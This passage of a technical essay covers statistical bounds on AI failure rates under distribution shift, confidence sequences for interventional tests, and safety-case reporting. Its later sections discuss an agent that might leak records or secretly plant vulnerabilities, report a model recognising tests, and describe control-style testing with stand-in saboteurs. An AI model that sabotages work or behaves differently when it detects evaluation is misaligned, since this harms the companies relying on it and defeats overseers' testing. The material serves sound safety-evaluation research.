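A distributionally robust bound is less extreme. It is the highest failure rate that a system could have under any distribution within a stated distance of a reference distribution, such as last month's traffic. With KL divergence as the distance, the bound is

$$\sup_Q\big\{Q(\text{failure}):\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho\big\},$$

where $P$ is the reference and $\rho$ is the radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, covers the general version, which replaces the failure rate with the average of any loss.

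The bound depends on $P$ only through the reference failure rate $p$, as Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, explain. Take any $Q$ within the radius and even out its changes, so that all failing cases become more common by one factor and all other cases become rarer by another. This leaves the failure rate under $Q$ unchanged and cannot increase the divergence. The highest possible rate $q$ therefore solves

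$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\rho.$$

For $p=0.1\%$ and $\rho=0.1$, the failure rate under the worst distribution is about 3.7%, or 37 times $p$. This bound is much tighter than the one from converting the KL radius into a total variation distance, which would allow a failure rate of over 22%.

A tester rarely knows $p$, so the next table uses 95% upper limits on $p$ from tests with no failures. The last column replaces KL divergence with half the chi-square divergence, which is the average of $(Q(x)/P(x)-1)^2$ under $P$. This changes the bound to $p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}$.

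| Tests without a failure | Limit on $p$ | Bound, KL radius 0.1 | Bound, chi-square radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.46% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1.6% | 0.14% |

Running a hundred times as many tests only about halves the KL bound. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that, for very small $p$, the bound shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln(1/p)$. KL and chi-square nearly agree on small shifts, but chi-square penalises large increases in the probability of rare cases more heavily. The shift that raises failures from 0.1% to 3.7% has a chi-square size of 0.67, far outside the radius. The choice of divergence is therefore an assumption about how sharply rare cases can become common. In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) build sets of distributions for specific kinds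 of uncertainty about rare events and describe bounds over such sets as a stress test. That description is fair because the bound gives the consequences of an assumed shift but no evidence that the real shift will be that small.

KL and chi-square bounds cover only reweightings of cases in the reference distribution, so a newly invented attack falls outside them at any radius. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a different distance that also covers corrupted data.

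Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, calculate a bound that covers new inputs and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. It uses the Hellinger distance, $H^2=\tfrac12\sum_x(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)})^2$, and needs only the mean and variance of a bounded loss on data from $P$. For a failure rate $p$ and radius $\rho$, the bound is

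$$p+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2p).$$

With $p=0.1\%$ and $\rho=0.1$, this gives 3.0%. With $p=0$ it still gives 2%, because a distribution at this distance can put 2% of its weight on inputs that never occur under $P$, and the system might fail on all of them. A version for finite samples adds a margin for sampling error.

Weber and colleagues applied the method to large image classifiers and to language models that classify text. In one test, a classifier had learned to tell low digits from high ones by colour, so it failed on images with the colours swapped. Mixing in known shares of these images produced shifts of known size, and the bound stayed fairly close to the measured error. *C-RAG* (2024) uses a similar Hellinger bound for language models that look up documents before they answer. Both methods require the user to supply the radius.

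### Where the radius comes from

A bound of 3.7% "within a KL distance of 0.1" is hard to interpret without knowing whether 0.1 is large. The KL distance is about 0.1 if one topic grows from 1% to 8% of all conversations, or from 50% to 72%, while the other topics keep their relative proportions. Such examples make a radius easier to judge, but they don't show which radius is right. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the real distance from data is generally difficult and largely an open problem.

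Measurements of past shifts provide some guidance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared WildChat prompts from different periods, user groups and places. On MAUVE, a similarity score where values near 0 indicate a large shift, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and those from different places averaged 0.05. A radius based on drift over time would therefore probably be too small for a launch in a new country. MAUVE compares compressed numerical representations of texts, so its scores don't convert directly into a KL radius.

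Observed failure rates can also help set the radius. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) suggests adjusting the parameters of a worst-case bound until it matches the performance measured in a new setting. Suppose the failure rate was 0.1% in the last test and 0.5% in use. If only the mix of inputs changed, the KL divergence between the test and use distributions was at least 0.004. Such figures from several releases would give the radius some basis, if future changes resemble past ones.

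Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call the choice of a plausible shift one of the biggest challenges for such bounds. They reverse the calculation. The tester names an intolerable average loss $y$, and the method finds the smallest KL shift that would produce it,

$$I_y=\sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y-\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]\big\},$$

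where $R$ is the loss in a single case. This requires a search over only one number, $\lambda$. If $R$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the answer is the left side of the earlier equation for $q$, with $y$ in place of $q$. For a reference rate of 0.1% and an intolerable rate of 1%, the shift is 0.014. A topic that grows from 1% to 3% of conversations produces a shift of about the same size, so even a modest change in use could be enough if it happened to favour the failing cases. Most changes of that size would do far less harm.

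Engineers usually find it easier to name an intolerable loss than a radius, but someone still has to judge whether a shift of 0.014 is likely. *The s-value* (2021), which calculates the smallest shift that would reverse the sign of a statistical finding, similarly argues that any threshold should depend on the shift one expects between settings.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Interventions on activations may have no deployment distribution to approximate, because nobody swaps activations in ordinary use. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) therefore requires the tester to declare the distributions of inputs and interventions, and it supports a statistically sound claim about the average score over them.

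Researchers often check their results during a test and stop once the evidence looks strong enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow this, because every additional look is another chance to be misled. CIF uses confidence sequences, which contain the true value at all sample sizes simultaneously with at least 95% probability. The simplest version divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible looks:

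$$\delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2},\qquad \text{half-width}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the total chance of an error is at most $\delta$. After 5,000 trials the half-width is 0.046, compared with 0.019 if the tester had fixed the sample size in advance.

A second version is usually narrower. For each candidate value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and bets against that value. If the candidate is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The sequence therefore excludes every candidate against which the gambler has at least 20. The gambler wins faster against false candidates when the scores vary little. For one simplified digit-recognition network, this version needed 64 trials to establish at least 90% agreement with the original, while the simple version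 needed 1,141.

CIF also allows a tester to search for failures without changing the claim. Let $\Pi$ be the declared intervention distribution and $\tilde q$ a distribution that concentrates on suspected weaknesses. The tester draws interventions from a mixture and multiplies each score by a weight:

$$q=(1-\alpha)\Pi+\alpha\tilde q,\qquad w(I)=\frac{\Pi(I)}{q(I)}\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose 1% of the interventions under $\Pi$ are severe, half of these cause a failure, and no others do, so the true failure rate is 0.5%. With $\alpha=0.3$ and a search that tries only severe interventions, severe interventions make up 30.7% of the sample, and about 15% of all trials fail. Weighting each severe trial by $0.01/0.307\approx0.033$ brings the average back to 0.5%. The tester can change $\tilde q$ after each result, as long as they choose the new $\tilde q$ before seeing the next score.

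The experiments do not yet show that searching for failures saves time. Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with a search that learned from earlier failures. Ordinary sampling took a median of 88 trials to show that a poor network was below 70% agreement, while the search took 118. Showing that a better network was above 90% took 1,217 trials with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the search. The poor network failed in almost half of all trials, so ordinary sampling found failures easily. The search should help more when failures are rare, but these experiments didn't test that.

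### Reporting several distributions

Asiaee's advice to report a small family of distributions also helps readers judge comparisons between explanations. The table compares two smaller networks with the simplified digit-recognition network whose agreement with the original fell sharply when the test swapped more units.

| Simplified network | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
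| 256 units, least variable units removed | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| 128 units, least variable units removed | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| 128 units, units merged | 0.956 | 0.483 |

The two networks with 128 units change order, but the gap of 0.010 at the higher probability is well within the half-width of 0.046. The evidence shows that the scores depend strongly on the distribution, but not that the ranking does.

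Results for several distributions also cover every mixture of those distributions, because the average over a mixture is the weighted average of the individual results. For the network with 256 units, if a share $w$ of the relevant interventions are severe and the rest mild, the estimated agreement is $0.990-0.301w$, which stays above 0.90 as long as $w$ is below about 30%. Reporting both results lets readers use their own value of $w$.

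Reporting results for several distributions requires wider confidence intervals. If a tester reports ten intervals and wants 95% confidence that all of them are right, each needs 99.5%. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar, 2025) presents a test of whether a declared change to the prompt alters the distribution of a language model's outputs. The test controls the error rate across several such changes. Neither method determines which distributions to include, so results from a family of only mild perturbations would still look reassuring.

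### Leaked data and rare sabotage

An assistant that can look up customers' confidential records might leak one, and an agent that writes and runs code for a company might occasionally sabotage that work, for example by planting a vulnerability. The table shows the choices that seem to fit each risk. Leaks have two columns because attackers and ordinary customers choose their inputs differently.

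| | Leak to an attacker | Leak in ordinary use | Sabotage by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs | The attacker, after seeing earlier responses | Customers who aren't trying to cause a leak | Users choose the tasks, but the agent may act only when it sees an opportunity |
| Cost of one failure | One record, or the whole database | Usually one record | Possibly irreversible damage, depending on permissions |
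| Set | Everything the interface accepts, within a limit on attempts | Conversations similar to past ones | Every action that the agent's permissions allow |
| Distribution | None | Recent conversations, with a stated radius | Replayed real tasks, with more weight on dangerous opportunities |
| Aggregation rule | Any success counts | Mean | Chance of at least one act during the whole deployment |

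Nobody can currently prove that a model will keep a secret under every prompt, but the company can limit which secrets the model has access to. If the database gives the assistant only the records of the customer who has logged in, no prompt can extract anyone else's, whatever the model does. The company's security claim then depends on ordinary access controls, which are much easier to verify. The assistant will still have access to some secrets, such as its own instructions. For these, the company can only have skilled attackers test the defence and adapt to it, then report how much time and how many attempts they had.

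In ordinary use, each leak harms roughly one customer and the harms add up, so it is sensible to aggregate them by taking the mean. But 3,000 conversations without a leak are weak evidence, because a limit of 0.1% still allows 1,000 leaks in a million conversations, and the KL bound of 3.7% allows 37,000. If some records are far more sensitive than others, the company should look at the worst outcomes as well as the mean. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to control such tail risks for any black-box model, but its guarantee holds only for prompts from the same distribution as the calibration data.

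Sabotage is harder to test because the agent may recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Judging by the shares of sessions it labelled as tests, the KL divergence of real conversations from ordinary evaluations is at least 4. This is a lower bound because grouping sessions by label can only reduce the divergence. With a divergence of 4, a failure rate of 0.1% in testing could become as much as 68% in use. Replayed tasks are a much better reference than ordinary evaluations.

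Even perfectly realistic tests can't establish that sabotage is rare enough. If the agent will perform a million tasks and the company accepts at most a 1% chance of any sabotage, the rate per task has to be below about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 300 million tests without a failure. Testing more tasks with dangerous opportunities and correcting with CIF's weights reduces the number of tests needed if the tester knows which opportunities matter, but the weights don't correct for an agent that recognises the test.

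The company would do better to assume that the agent will attempt sabotage and make a claim about the safeguards. People or another model can play the saboteur, choose the actions that are hardest to detect, and measure how often the safeguards stop them. This is a worst case over a set of actions that the company controls, since it decides what the agent may do. The result is credible only if the stand-in saboteur is at least as good at sabotage as the agent, which is also an assumption.

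### What a safety case should state

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", according to a definition cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until they retire the system.

Existing guidance already asks for much of what a reader of perturbation tests needs to know. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what the safety case covers, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the claim applies. In its example, a company called RobotCorp vouches for its own configuration of a Gemini 2.5 agent but not for the underlying model. The approach also tracks "defeaters", which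 are reasons to doubt the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a separate category for claims that hold only within defined operating boundaries. Claims based on perturbation tests belong there, and the test distribution is one of their boundaries. For such a claim, the safety case should state:

- the base distribution, including its source, its dates and the kinds of use it leaves out
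- the perturbation set, and what prevents changes outside it
- the perturbation distribution and the evidence for it, or the fact that the claim is a worst case
- the score, the aggregation rule, the threshold, and the number of uses or attempts that the claim covers
- the radius of any distributionally robust bound, the divergence, and the smallest shift that would break the threshold
- the results under other reasonable distributions, including unfavourable ones
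- the changes that would require a new test.

Even a new prompt template can require a new test. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers only when it is confident enough, with a 10% limit on its risk of error. Switching to a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the measured risk to 20.3%. With a more formal template, it was 7.8%. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples with the reasoning template brought the risk down to 6.7%.

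For leaks in ordinary use, the assistant's safety case might include this statement: "We found no leaks in 3,000 conversations drawn at random from March. With 95% confidence, the leak rate for that month's use is below 0.1%. The rate would stay below 4% under any change in use within a KL distance of 0.1, but a change at a distance of 0.014 could take it past our limit of 1%. This claim does not cover deliberate attacks, conversations that customers deleted, or versions of the assistant with new tools."
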